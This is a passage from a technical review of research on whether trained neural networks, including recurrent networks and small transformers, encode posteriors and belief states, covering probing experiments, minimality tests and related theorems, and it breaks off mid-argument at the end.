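This is consistent with the theorem. On a trial with a known question, exact reports depend only on the single number c · μ. The boundary matrix for that trial has one row, so it cannot have full rank in two dimensions. As with too few questions, training discarded information that the network could have kept.

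The timing of the cue is probably crucial. If the cue came only after the last observation, the network's state just before it would have to support an exact report on either question. Because the two boundaries are perpendicular, that state would have to determine the full sample mean, even though the network answers only one question per trial.

Vafidis and colleagues argue that keeping a separate line of stable states for each question is also wasteful. They count 3^D lines for all the questions that add, subtract or ignore each of D coordinates. The count falls to (3^D − 1)/2 if we leave out the question that ignores every coordinate and treat questions with opposite signs as the same boundary. For ten coordinates, that is 29,524 lines, while a network that answered all of these questions at once would need to store only ten numbers.

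### The missing comparison with untrained networks

The held-out quadrant tests whether the linear code is the same everywhere, and varying the questions and the noise shows that the estimate depends on the task. The paper does not report another useful control, a probe on an untrained network. This matters because random features can make a quantity easier to extract, as Alain and Bengio found with handwritten digits. Here the input passes through a random encoder with 40 outputs, from which a linear probe might recover an observation quite well.

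We can rule out part of this explanation by calculation. No function of a single observation can have an r² above 0.693, and no function of nine observations can exceed 0.953. A score of 0.96 therefore requires a state that combines at least ten observations. A random recurrent network also keeps some information about past inputs, and how much depends on its initial weights. We would have to run the probe on such a network to learn how much of the 0.96 is due to training.

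A second useful comparison would have the probe predict the sample mean instead of x*. Observation noise would then no longer limit the score, and a state that encoded the sample mean linearly would score 1. Any shortfall from 1 would directly measure the network's own errors.

### Hidden categories and a winner-take-all layer

*Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein, 2026) proves a related theorem for hidden factors that are categories, such as shape and colour. A block of zeros with a single 1 encodes each factor's category, and the blocks joined together form the vector z. The network receives a scrambled version of z that loses no information. Its second-to-last layer consists of winner-take-all groups. In each group, the unit with the largest input outputs 1 and the others output 0.

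The theory has no observation noise, but the correct answers are still graded. In each task, z comes from one of two classes with different probabilities for each category, and the network has to report the probability of the first class. For independent factors this probability is exactly sigmoid(Wz), where the task matrix W has one row per task. If the network's layer outputs ẑ and its readout weights are W_out, optimal reports require W_out ẑ = Wz, and if W has full rank,

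z = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ W_out ẑ

The argument is the same as in the full-rank theorem, except that linear recovery is exact because both sides use the same sigmoid. Randomness in the classes plays the role of observation noise in the original theorem.

If the winner-take-all layer has as many groups as there are factors, and all groups and factors have the same number of categories, the layer must reproduce the hidden categories exactly, apart from their order. Different values of z need different values of ẑ, so the network must use every combination of winners. By the formula above, each entry of z is a sum of contributions from the groups. If two groups affected the same entry, varying them independently would produce at least three sums, but the entry can only be 0 or 1. Each entry must therefore depend on a single group. Counting how often each category occurs shows that the entry depends on a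 single unit in that group, so each unit corresponds to one category.

This conclusion about form is far stronger than the one Vafidis and colleagues reach, but much of it comes from the architecture. When Gutheil and colleagues replaced the hard winner-take-all groups with softmax units, several of which can be partly active at once, the outputs were too blurred to identify the categories.

The experiments used five factors of five categories each, and a run counted as perfect if its average error in probability was below one in a million. With 30 tasks, three of five runs were perfect, and all three recovered the categories. According to the theorem, 25 tasks should be enough for full rank, but 20 also worked in three of five runs. Twenty can suffice because the five entries for each factor always add up to 1, so only four are free, which leaves 5 × 4 = 20 unknowns. With 15 tasks or fewer,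 no run was perfect, although perfect solutions exist for any number of tasks.

The match between groups and factors matters less in practice than in the proof. With ten units per group and factors of three to nine categories, four of five runs solved all 50 tasks perfectly, and in each of those runs every category had its own unit or set of units. The fifth run recovered 28 of 30 categories. Larger groups do allow other solutions. In an experiment with images of coloured shapes, three runs represented all 29 categories separately and had average errors of 0.00018 to 0.00019. Another run represented only 26 separately but had an error of 0.00020, so almost identical outputs came from different internal codes.

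## Cue combination and Kalman filtering: networks that may only copy their inputs

A flexible probe that recovers an estimate from a hidden state may be computing that estimate itself, from observations that the state merely stores. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, call inferring from such a probe that the network performs inference the "readout fallacy". They propose a stricter test that also measures how much of the input the network has discarded. The networks they trained on three standard inference tasks gave close to optimal answers but failed this test.

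### Copying satisfies the inequality too

The data processing inequality cannot distinguish copying from inference, because both can preserve all the information about x*. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* proves that BERT's one-to-one map from sentences to vectors loses no information. The proof applies the inequality to the map and then to its inverse, and does not depend on anything BERT has learned.

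Equality also holds if inference produces a sufficient statistic. Suppose x* is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each of three observations shows the right value with probability 0.8. One network stores the list of observations, and another stores only how many of them were 1. Both states carry 0.59 bits about x*, but the list carries 2.76 bits about the observations and the count carries 2.00. The other 0.76 bits specify the order of the observations, which is irrelevant to x*. Detecting copying therefore requires looking at I(X; Z), the information the state keeps about its inputs, which the inequality does not limit from above.

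Even an untrained network can keep all the information in its input. *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer* (Xie, 2026) studies a layer with random Gaussian weights whose units output zero when their total input is negative. Such a layer loses no information if different inputs always give different outputs. For large layers, the probability that a layer has this property jumps from near 0 to near 1 as the number of output units per input dimension passes a threshold. Xie proves that the threshold is at least 4 and below 7, and numerical calculations put it near 6.7. With carefully chosen weights, two output units per input dimension are enough, one for the positive part of that dimension's value and one for the negative part.

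If the inputs are whole numbers, such as counts of nerve impulses, a single active unit can in principle preserve all of them, because with random weights the chance that two different lists of counts give the unit exactly the same positive value is zero. But no practical probe could read a hundred counts from one number. The theoretical amount of information is therefore almost useless as a measure of copying, so experiments measure how well a realistic probe reconstructs the inputs.

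### Orhan and Ma's third cue

The networks that Kalburge and Lengyel tested come from an earlier, more optimistic study, *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback* (Orhan and Ma, 2017), in which small networks learned nine tasks from perception research. In the simplest task, cue combination, two populations of simulated neurons respond to the same stimulus, much as the sight and sound of a car both indicate its distance. Each neuron has a preferred stimulus value and fires a random number of spikes, which is higher on average when the stimulus is close to that value. A gain multiplies the average counts and varies from trial to trial, so some cues are more reliable than others. Orhan and Ma trained the networks to minimise squared error, with only the true stimulus as feedback.

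With a flat prior, the posterior mean is an average of the preferred values φᵢ, weighted by the spike counts rᵢ from both populations:

posterior mean = Σ φᵢrᵢ / Σ rᵢ

The posterior variance is inversely proportional to the total count Σ rᵢ. More spikes therefore mean a narrower posterior.

Training with squared error rewards a network only for estimating the posterior mean accurately. To test whether the hidden layer had also kept the width of the posterior, Orhan and Ma froze it, connected it to a larger network with a third population of neurons, and trained the rest of that network to combine all three cues. Suppose the first two cues together point to 1.0, and the third points to 2.0 with 10 spikes. The best combined estimate is 1.5 if the first two cues produced 10 spikes in total, but 1.2 if they produced 40. A frozen layer that passed on only its mean would send the same signal in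 both cases, so the larger network could not produce both estimates.

The combined networks came close to the optimum, including when the frozen layer came from a different task, coordinate transformation. In that task, the two populations encode different quantities and the network estimates their sum. For example, adding the direction of the eyes to an object's position relative to the eyes gives the object's position relative to the head. Orhan and Ma concluded that probabilistic inference "emerges naturally in generic neural networks". In Nature Communications' *Peer Review File* (2017), a reviewer called the third-cue test "a cool idea" for detecting an implicit posterior.

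Kalburge and Lengyel point out, however, that a frozen layer that passed on its inputs unchanged would do just as well, because the newly trained part of the network could do the inference. Orhan and Ma come close to this objection in their discussion. They expected information about the width to be recoverable in general, because even a small number of random projections of an input can preserve most of its information.

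Their experiments do show that training the hidden layer helps. When they left its weights random and trained only the linear readout, the root-mean-square error in cue combination was more than twice the optimum. The posterior mean is a ratio of two sums, and a linear readout cannot compute a ratio from raw counts, so the trained hidden layers must do most of the computation. The third-cue test does not settle whether they also compute anything about the width.

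Orhan and Ma did find a pattern in how hidden activity reflected the width. In tasks where the best estimate does not depend on the overall gain, more reliable inputs activated fewer hidden units, but more strongly. In a coordinate transformation network, input strength correlated with the sparsity of hidden activity at 0.81 and with its average at only 0.09. But when Orhan and Ma replaced the linear readout with one that divides by total activity, the average reflected reliability instead. The same reviewer asked whether the analysis then meant much, since nobody knows which readout is appropriate for a brain. Orhan and Ma replied that linear readouts are a common assumption in the field.

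### The Kalman filter

Kalburge and Lengyel repeated the two static tasks and added a third in which the hidden variable changes over time:

x*ₜ = 0.75 x*ₜ₋₁ + process noise (variance 0.5)

Xₜ = x*ₜ + measurement noise (variance ν)

At every step the network must estimate the current x* from all observations so far. If ν is known, the best method is the Kalman filter, which stores only a mean m and a variance v. At each step it predicts that x* has mean 0.75m and variance P = 0.75²v + 0.5. It then moves the prediction part of the way toward the new observation:

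m_new = 0.75m + K(Xₜ − 0.75m), where K = P / (P + ν)

v_new = (1 − K)P

The fraction K settles at 0.71 when ν is 0.25 and at 0.38 when ν is 1.25, so the filter gives its observations less weight when they are noisier. When ν is known, the variance does not depend on the observations, so it follows the same schedule on every trial.

In the experiment, the noise level ν takes one of five values from 0.25 to 1.25 and stays fixed during a trial of 40 steps. The network has to infer it from the scatter of the observations. An exact solution would run five Kalman filters, one for each noise level, and weight each by how well it has predicted the observations so far. The posterior variance then depends on the data. The networks for this task were recurrent and had 13 hidden units, too few to store each of the 40 observations in a separate unit.

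### Probing for the posterior and for the inputs

The experimenter can calculate the exact posterior in all three tasks. Kalburge and Lengyel trained a flexible probe to predict this posterior from the hidden state, dividing the range of x* into 200 to 300 bins. They also trained flexible probes to reconstruct the inputs from the hidden state. In the static tasks, one probe had to reconstruct all 100 spike counts. In the Kalman task, separate probes had to reconstruct the latest observation and those from one, two, four and seven steps earlier.

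To give the scores reference points, Kalburge and Lengyel built two benchmark networks by hand, one copying and one probabilistic. In the static tasks, the copying network passes its inputs straight into the hidden layer. In the Kalman task, it stores the last 13 observations, which is enough to reproduce the Kalman filter almost perfectly. They computed the probabilistic network's state from the exact posterior, so the state contains little else about the inputs.

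Kalburge and Lengyel distinguish two senses in which a state can represent a posterior. In the strong sense, the posterior can be recovered from the state, and the state has irreversibly lost all other information about the inputs. In the weak sense, the state may keep other information, as long as a linear map can extract the posterior. They test for the weak sense by comparing the flexible posterior probe with a linear one.

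| Network | How well the posterior can be recovered | How well the inputs can be recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Copying benchmark | Well | Well |
| Probabilistic benchmark | Well | Poorly |
| Trained on the static tasks | Satisfactorily | About as well as from the copying benchmark |
| Trained on the Kalman task | Worse than from either benchmark | Less well for older observations, but better than from the probabilistic benchmark |

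The static networks therefore reformatted their inputs without compressing them. An earlier conference abstract, *Probabilistic representations fail to emerge in task-optimized neural networks* (2025), reports the same result for three scales of initial weights. With small initial weights, some coordinate transformation networks compressed their inputs early in training, but they soon switched to a code from which the posterior was easier to recover.

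The results were different when Kalburge and Lengyel trained static networks only on low gains and tested them on higher ones. In this extrapolation setting, most clearly in cue combination, the posterior was at first highly recoverable from the state. As training went on, the network lost input information, including information about the width. It ended up close to a reference model that knows the exact posterior mean but assumes the same variance on every trial. (The reference is approximate. Kalburge and Lengyel set the fixed variance to the harmonic mean of the true variances, but under the measure they use to train the probes, the best choice is the ordinary average.)

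The recurrent networks did discard some of their input, especially older observations. This is only weak evidence of inference, because an observation's weight in the optimal filter falls by more than half with each step. After seven steps, it is below 0.5 percent of the weight of the newest observation. Surprisingly, training made the posterior harder to recover from the states and left the inputs less compressed.

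Kalburge and Lengyel also cut the recurrent networks to five hidden units, expecting this to force the networks to summarize their inputs compactly. The networks still performed well, but the posterior was no easier to recover from their hidden units than from the copying benchmark. At that size, the benchmark could no longer store enough observations to determine the posterior.

There was little sign of the weak sense either. In cue combination the linear probe did about as well as the flexible one, but the same was true of the copying benchmark. The reason is that, for Poisson spike counts and evenly spaced neurons, the log posterior is already a weighted sum of the counts:

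ln P(x* | r) = Σ rᵢ ln fᵢ(x*) + constant

where fᵢ(x*) is the average response of neuron i. In coordinate transformation, the trained network's code was more linear than a copy, but the gap between the linear and flexible probes was about the same as in untrained networks. In the Kalman task, Kalburge and Lengyel saw little evidence of a linear code for the posterior.

### Why these results do not contradict the theorems

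The forcing theorems establish what an optimal state must contain, and the test of minimality checks whether it contains anything more. A network that copies its inputs and also computes the required output satisfies every theorem described so far.

In the static tasks, squared error and the linear readout require only that a linear map recover the posterior mean from the state, and one does, at least approximately. The loss does not reward keeping the posterior's width or penalise keeping the inputs. By the lemma on preserved information, a state that retains its inputs determines the whole posterior, which is enough to explain why the posterior probe succeeded. In the extrapolation runs, the networks lost the width during training, which shows that they did not need it.

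The Kalman task is more demanding because the posterior width at one step affects the best estimate at the next. Orhan and Ma used this argument for their version of the task, in which the input's reliability changes at every step and can be read from the total spike count. If two histories lead to the same posterior mean but different widths, the same next input requires a different estimate after each, so an optimal network must be in different states after the two histories. A network whose estimates are exactly optimal at every step must therefore have a state that determines the width as well as the mean, even though the loss is only squared error.

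For a nearly optimal network, the strength of this argument depends on how much ignoring the width would increase the error, and in Kalburge and Lengyel's version the increase is very small. A filter that always used K = 0.48, whatever the noise level, would settle at an average squared error of 0.363, while one given the true noise level would reach 0.345. Tracking the noise level can therefore improve the root-mean-square error by at most 2.6 percent. A network could perform well in this task while storing little more than a running average, so it is not surprising that the posterior was hard to recover. Orhan and Ma's version would be a better place to apply the two probes, because the gain there can change tenfold from one step to the next and a reference model that ignored reliability did much worse than the optimum.

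The result with five hidden units is also weaker than it looks. The exact posterior is a mixture of five Gaussians with known widths, so describing it takes nine numbers (five means and four free weights). Five units cannot hold nine independent numbers in any simple format. A cruder summary, such as one mean and a rough estimate of the noise, would fit in five units, but encoding the noise estimate barely lowers the loss.

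A similar problem affects a test in which Kalburge and Lengyel shrank the hidden layer of the cue combination networks from 200 units to 6, and performance fell considerably. They count four sufficient statistics for this task and argue that a network able to organise itself around them should have kept its performance. But the readout is linear and the posterior mean is a ratio, so the hidden layer has to approximate a division as well as store the statistics, and that may take many more than six units.

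The networks of Vafidis and colleagues might do better on minimality, because their two-dimensional sheet of stable states can store a running estimate but not 20 separate observations. Nobody has reported testing whether they do.

### Is minimality a fair requirement?

Kalburge and Lengyel require the state to be minimal, containing the posterior and nothing else, because such a state must ignore every irrelevant feature of the input. A researcher can test whether a state ignores contrast or gain by varying each in turn, but can never be sure of having listed every irrelevant feature. A minimal state is also easier for later stages to use, since they don't have to separate the posterior from anything else.

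However, good performance does not require discarding information. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) built *i-RevNet*, an image classifier in which every layer before the final averaging step can be inverted exactly. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, it had an error of 24.7 percent, the same as an ordinary ResNet-50, but it had about seven times as many parameters. A version with roughly as many parameters as the ResNet-50 had an error of 26.7 percent. The inputs remained fully recoverable in both versions of i-RevNet, but the layers still brought images of the same category closer together and separated the categories. These layers would fail a test of minimality, although they clearly do more than copy their inputs.

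Kalburge and Lengyel make some allowance for this. They apply the requirement only to a specific circuit, because early stages such as the light receptors of the eye are supposed to preserve their input. They also accept that an agent may be unwise to destroy information irreversibly if it does not know which tasks it will face later. They therefore introduce the weak sense, in which a circuit may keep other information as long as the posterior is linearly accessible.

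With that allowance, failing the strong test shows only that the state contains more than the posterior. The network may still have computed the posterior and kept a copy of its inputs alongside it. The result also depends on the probe. Kalburge and Lengyel deliberately used a powerful one to reconstruct the inputs, and they note that if only a very large probe can do this, the leftover information may not affect simpler downstream circuits. Their static networks also had a single hidden layer, so there was no later layer to compress the inputs. They say depth, dropout, added noise and the loss function might change the outcome.

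The obvious alternative to requiring compression is to restrict the probe. Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues (2024), in *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer*, give the example of the retina, whose responses contain all the information that later brain areas use to recognise an object. Reading the object's category from those responses would take a readout about as complex as the visual system itself, whereas a linear readout is enough in a later area, the inferotemporal cortex. This difference is a good reason to say that the later area represents the category and the retina does not, whether or not the later area has discarded the rest of the image. But in cue combination, a linear probe cannot distinguish inference from copying, because the log posterior is already a linear function of the raw inputs.

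Lippl and colleagues propose two other tests, both matters of degree. One is whether the state represents uncertainty in the same way whatever its source. If fog and darkness make a car's distance equally uncertain, the part of the state that encodes the uncertainty should be about the same in both cases. A copy of the inputs would fail, because it represents fog and darkness differently. Unlike with strict minimality, a state can pass this test while keeping some information about the source, although the evidence is clearer when it keeps less.

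The other test is whether a readout learned under low uncertainty still works under high uncertainty. Suppose a subject learns to report the expected value of x², which for a Gaussian posterior with mean μ and standard deviation s is μ² + s². With μ = 1 and s = 0.1, the answer is 1.01, so a subject who squares the estimate will appear to have learned the task. If s rises to 1, the correct answer is 2, but squaring the estimate still gives 1. Answering correctly without further training would be hard to explain unless the subject was using the posterior's width. Orhan and Ma's third-cue test is easier to pass because they trained the new part of the network on the three-cue task itself, so that part could learn to do the inference from a copy of the inputs.

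By the same reasoning, Lippl and colleagues argue that optimal cue combination is not good evidence of a probabilistic representation, even when the subject has never seen the two cues together. The most probable value given both cues is the one that maximises the sum of two log likelihoods and a log prior. A system that scores candidate values with one function per cue and adds the scores would give the same answers without representing any probabilities.

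Both of their tests work only if the uncertainty varies. In the main experiments of Vafidis and colleagues, it barely varies except near the edges of the square, so a state that encodes the whole posterior is almost impossible to distinguish from one that encodes only its mean.

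## Next-token prediction: from the posterior mean to the whole posterior

A network trained with squared error outputs a single number, and the posterior mean is enough to compute the optimal one. A language model instead outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) at each position in a text, and its expected loss is lowest when those probabilities are exact. These probabilities can depend on more of the posterior than its mean. Next-token prediction forces a recurrent network to encode the whole posterior in its hidden state, up to differences that could never affect a future token. It doesn't force a transformer to do this, because later positions can still access the earlier tokens.

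### Predictive sufficiency

Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, ask what the state of an ideal next-item predictor should contain. They call a summary s of the first n items predictive sufficient if it predicts the next item as well as the items themselves do:

P(Xₙ₊₁ | X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(Xₙ₊₁ | s)

The paper's proposition is about exchangeable data, meaning sequences whose probability stays the same when the items are reordered. Repeated independent measurements of a fixed x* are exchangeable. According to the proposition, if a readout turns the network's state into the correct next-item distribution at every length n, the state is a sufficient statistic. The state would then determine the whole posterior of x*.

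Zhang and colleagues first argue that the state is predictive sufficient because it gives the right prediction. They then cite a textbook result that predictive sufficiency and ordinary sufficiency are equivalent for exchangeable data. But the equivalence holds in general only if "predictive sufficient" covers the joint distribution of all future items, and the equation above covers only the next one.

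Different posteriors can give the same next-token prediction. Suppose someone picks one of three coins at random, with probabilities of heads of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and tosses it repeatedly. The network sees each result with probability 0.5 and otherwise sees a blank. After "heads, tails" the posterior over the three coins is (0.21, 0.58, 0.21). After two blanks it is still (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The posterior mean of the heads probability is 0.5 in both cases, so the correct prediction for the next item is also the same: heads 0.25, tails 0.25, blank 0.5.

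A network could recompute this prediction from the full sequence at every length and keep nothing else in its state. This network would meet the proposition's condition, but its state would not be a sufficient statistic, because it would be identical for two different posteriors. Those posteriors lead to different predictions one item later. If the next item is heads, the probability of heads on the following visible toss is 0.63 in the first case and 0.71 in the second. With less symmetrical coins, exact ties like this are rare, but near-ties are common, and a network can use the same state for both posteriors in a near-tie with almost no increase in prediction error.

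A direct calculation shows that the conclusion still holds for the three kinds of data in the main tests. With Gaussian data of unknown mean and precision, the next-item distribution is a Student t distribution. Its centre gives the sample mean, and its width then gives the scatter around that mean. With exponential data, the next-item distribution determines the sum of the observations. With Bernoulli data (zeros and ones), under the prior used in the tests, the probability of a 1 after k ones in n items is (2 + k)/(10 + n), which determines k if n is known.

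### What small transformers encoded

Zhang and colleagues trained three-layer transformers with 128-dimensional states on 10,000 sequences of 500 items each, then fitted linear probes to the state at the last item. The probes recovered the mean and precision of the Gaussian data and the means of the Bernoulli and exponential data. They also did well on sequences from a different prior, such as one that centred the Gaussian means on 5 instead of 1. The linear probe was less accurate for the higher moments of the posterior, and a probe with one hidden layer recovered those better.

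The Gaussian precision could be recovered from the network's state, although the training task did not require it. Zhang and colleagues remark that the best strategy under the training loss is to predict the mean of the items so far (strictly, the posterior mean), which does not depend on the scatter of the data. A network that outputs only a mean does not meet the proposition's condition, so its state could have omitted the precision without losing accuracy. The proposition therefore does not explain why the state encoded the precision, which was a result of how training went.

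A 128-dimensional state can easily store ten numbers, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether their probes relied on a stored copy of the inputs. A probe on the state at the tenth item recovered that item perfectly but gave only noisy estimates of the previous nine. Probes on the same state recovered accurate sufficient statistics for all ten items. Some correlation with the earlier items is unavoidable. A state that held only the sample mean and the tenth item would let a linear probe explain about 56 percent of the variance in each of the other nine under the Gaussian prior in this experiment.

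This looks more like inference than the results of Kalburge and Lengyel do, but their static networks had nowhere else to store the inputs. In a transformer, each earlier item has its own position, whose activations later positions can attend to. The tenth state can therefore discard the ninth item without the network losing it. A linear probe could also miss a copy that is encoded nonlinearly.

In another test, the items were random points inside one of 784 possible rectangles, and the probe had to identify the rectangle. It succeeded in 87 percent of cases after 20 points and in 99.5 percent after 50. The posterior is a list of 784 probabilities, but for a known number of points it depends only on the smallest and largest value of each coordinate, so four numbers in the state would be enough to determine it.

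### Belief states and the emission matrix

When the hidden variable changes over time, the posterior to track is the belief state. The standard setting is a hidden Markov model, in which a process moves among a fixed set of states with fixed probabilities and at each step emits a token whose probability depends on the current state. These process states belong to the source of the data, and the network receives only the tokens. The belief state is the probability of each process state given the tokens so far.

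The probability of each next token is an average over the process states, weighted by the belief. Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2008), in *A Spectral Algorithm for Learning Hidden Markov Models*, write this as

p = O b

where b is the belief about the process state that will emit the next token, p is the list of next-token probabilities, and the emission matrix O has one column per process state and one row per token. Zhang and colleagues use the same relation to argue that a state "need only represent" the posterior. That shows the belief is enough for the prediction. It is also necessary if p determines b, and for arbitrary beliefs this happens exactly when the columns of O are linearly independent. Full rank has returned, with O in place of the boundary matrix C.

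Hsu and colleagues assume full rank in a method for learning such models from data. They explain that this assumption rules out any process state whose emission probabilities are a mixture of other states' probabilities. The three coins, now with every toss visible, include such a state. They form a hidden Markov model whose process state never changes. If a stands for heads, the three states emit a with probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, so the middle state is an even mixture of the other two.

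Under the belief (0, 1, 0), the coin is certainly fair, while under (0.5, 0, 0.5) it is certainly biased, but in an unknown direction.

| Forecast | Belief (0, 1, 0) | Belief (0.5, 0, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| The next token is a | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The token after that is a | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both are a | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| The later one is a, if the earlier one is | 0.5 | 0.82 |

Perfect one-step prediction therefore does not force the belief into the state. A correct forecast of two tokens in a row does, because the three equations

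b₁ + b₂ + b₃ = 1

0.9 b₁ + 0.5 b₂ + 0.1 b₃ = P(a)

0.81 b₁ + 0.25 b₂ + 0.01 b₃ = P(aa)

have only one solution. Hsu and colleagues likewise note that looking at several consecutive tokens can relax their rank condition.

If two process states generate exactly the same distribution of futures, no forecast of any length can separate them, and an optimal network may treat them as one. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, avoid this problem by putting two histories in the same "causal state" if both give the same distribution over everything that follows. Forecasts of L + 1 tokens divide the histories at least as finely as forecasts of L tokens, and as L grows, these divisions converge to the causal states.

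They prove that the causal state predicts the future as well as the full history does. They separately prove, in the Refinement Lemma, that any summary that predicts futures of all lengths as well as the full history does must determine the causal state, except on histories of probability zero. They add that a summary that only has to predict the next L tokens can merge histories whose futures differ after that point.

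### What a recurrent network has to carry forward

A recurrent network trained on next-token prediction needs the information for long forecasts, even though its training appears to use only the shortest one, L = 1. As in the Kalman task, this is because the network computes each new state from only the old state and the new token.

Suppose two histories leave such a network in the same state. Any continuation then takes it through the same later states and the same outputs. If all its next-token probabilities are exact, they multiply into the probability of the whole continuation, for example

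P(aa | history) = P(a | history) × P(a | history, a)

Each continuation must therefore have the same probability after either history, so the two histories belong to the same causal state. The network's state thus determines the causal state, and with it every aspect of the belief that could affect predictions of the future. By the same reasoning, the proposition of Zhang and colleagues does hold for recurrent networks on sequences of unlimited length, provided that different values of x* generate different data.

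In the coin example, a recurrent network that used one state for both beliefs would predict the next token correctly. But if that token were an a, the network would then have to give the same probability for both beliefs, when the correct probabilities are 0.5 and 0.82. If the two beliefs are equally common, the best single prediction is 0.66, which raises the expected loss on the token after the a by about 0.06 nats. Training to reduce the loss therefore clearly favors separate states.

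In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) prove a formal version that also covers networks with randomness in their states. They assume that the state gives the correct next-token distribution, and that the state and the next token together give the correct distribution of the next state. A recurrent network meets the second condition by construction. When both conditions hold, the state contains enough information to generate the whole future with the right probabilities, which is their definition of a belief state.

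The full history also meets this definition, so the theorem forces neither compression nor a linear format.

### Why a transformer can avoid it

A transformer's final-layer state at one position does not have to support later predictions, because later positions can read the earlier tokens again through attention. Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *The Belief State Transformer*, prove with a three-token example that such a state need not be a belief state. The training sequences are ACA and BCB, in equal proportion. The token after an opening A or B is always C, so the final-layer state can be the same in both cases. At the C, the network attends to the opening token and predicts A or B accordingly. All its predictions are exact, even though the final-layer state at the opening token does not record which token it was. A recurrent network with the same state in both cases would have to guess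 the last token, because it cannot read the opening token again.

Training the network to forecast several later tokens still does not force its state to encode the whole posterior if it forecasts each token separately. The counterexample of Hu and colleagues uses four equally likely sequences, DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA, in which the two tokens after D match and the two after S differ. After either D or S, each later token on its own is equally likely to be A or B, so a network can make these forecasts correctly from a state that does not record which one it saw. Similarly, both beliefs about the coins give each future toss a 0.5 probability of heads and differ only in their joint forecasts of several tosses.

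The recurrent argument also applies to everything a transformer carries forward, namely the stored activations at all earlier positions. The conclusion is then true but nearly trivial, because those activations usually contain the tokens themselves.

Both groups at Microsoft Research responded by changing the training task. Hu and colleagues add a second encoder that reads the end of the sequence backwards, and they train the network to predict both the token after the beginning and the token before the ending. A network that does this perfectly can generate the future from its last token back to its first, which requires the joint distribution of future tokens. Teoh and colleagues instead train a small extra network to predict the transformer's next state from its current state and the next token. This makes the transformer's next state predictable from those two inputs, as a recurrent network's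 is by design. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) uses the one-step version of this loss in a language model for the same reason.

### Belief geometry in trained transformers

Ordinary training can still produce belief states, even though it does not force a network to form them. The best-known evidence comes from Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained four-layer transformers on sequences from small hidden Markov models and fitted a linear map from the residual stream to the exact belief. The residual stream, which had 64 dimensions here, is the vector at each position that each layer reads and adds to.

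The main example, a process called Mess3, has three states and three tokens. The possible beliefs form a fractal pattern inside a triangle. The linear map recovered the same pattern in a two-dimensional subspace of the final layer, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when the researchers fitted the map on 20 percent of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

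The fractal is striking, but in Mess3 it is already present in the correct output. According to the transition probabilities in the paper, each process state emits its own favoured token with probability 0.7725 and each of the others with probability 0.11375. The next-token probability for the token that state i favours is therefore

pᵢ = 0.114 + 0.659 bᵢ

so the next-token probabilities trace the same fractal at two thirds of its size. O has full rank, and any network with exact outputs must have a state that determines the belief. The linearity is a further finding. A transformer's output layer exponentiates its logits and rescales them to sum to one (a softmax), so apart from a final normalisation step, the state must contain the logarithms of the probabilities linearly. The belief is linear in the probabilities themselves.

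The hidden Markov experiments of Zhang and colleagues have the same limitation. Their process had four states and 64 tokens, and a random emission matrix of that shape has full rank. Their probe identified the most probable next process state in 91 percent of cases. It did less well on the posterior over the process state that had just emitted a token, with 87 percent accuracy and six times the squared error. This fits the idea that the network's state is organised around the next prediction, although part of the difference may arise because the next-state posterior is smoother and so easier to fit.

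In a second process from the 2024 experiments, many of the 36 possible beliefs do give identical next-token predictions. The process emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. After the first bit of a triple, an observer who knows the position expects 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the first bit was. The observer's belief still has to record that bit, because the third bit depends on it.

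No single layer, including the final one, represented the beliefs well here, but when Shai and colleagues joined the activations of all layers into one long vector, a linear map recovered the beliefs. Distances between the recovered points matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token probabilities. A longer vector makes a close fit easier, but the fit also improved as the network's loss fell during training, which suggests that the probe was detecting something the network had learned.

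Shai and colleagues hypothesise that optimal prediction requires the belief to be present somewhere across the layers at every position. They acknowledge that the argument, which is clear for recurrent networks, is "much less obvious" for transformers. A transformer can predict optimally without encoding the belief at every position, as a longer version of Hu and colleagues' example shows. Adding one token to each sequence gives ACCA and BCCB. At the first C, the next token is certainly C, so no layer at that position needs any trace of the opening token. At the second C, the transformer can retrieve the opening token directly.

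Optimal prediction does not force a network to represent its beliefs linearly either. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that predicts the three-bit process perfectly without doing so. Their probe recovered beliefs linearly from the trained networks, but they did not test whether the networks use those beliefs, so the causal question remains open.

### Factored representations

A belief over many process states takes up many dimensions, unless the process has independent parts. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) built sequences from five independent processes running side by side. Three were Mess3 processes with three sub-tokens each, and the other two were of a different kind, with four sub-tokens each. Each combination of sub-tokens became a single arbitrary token, 432 in all, so the token labels did not reveal the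 sub-tokens.

Each part is described by a belief, or a close equivalent of one, that varies in two dimensions. A network could track the joint belief over all combinations, which varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or track the five parts separately, which takes only 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions. If the parts are independent, neither option loses information.

The trained transformers used the smaller format. At the start of training, about 100 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variance in their activations. By the end, 11 dimensions were enough, whereas the joint format would have needed 135. Linear maps recovered the belief for every part, and the subspaces for different parts were close to perpendicular. The main networks had only 120 dimensions, too few for the joint format, but networks with 480 gave similar results. Linear maps also recovered the beliefs for all five parts from recurrent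 networks, though the variance was less sharply concentrated in the larger ones.

The networks here used about 11 residual-stream dimensions, although the smallest joint model of the data has 243 states. These results correct the 2024 paper's suggestion that a network with minimal loss needs as many dimensions as the smallest model has states.

The shape of the output layer may explain much of the preference. For independent parts, the log probability of a token is a sum over its sub-tokens:

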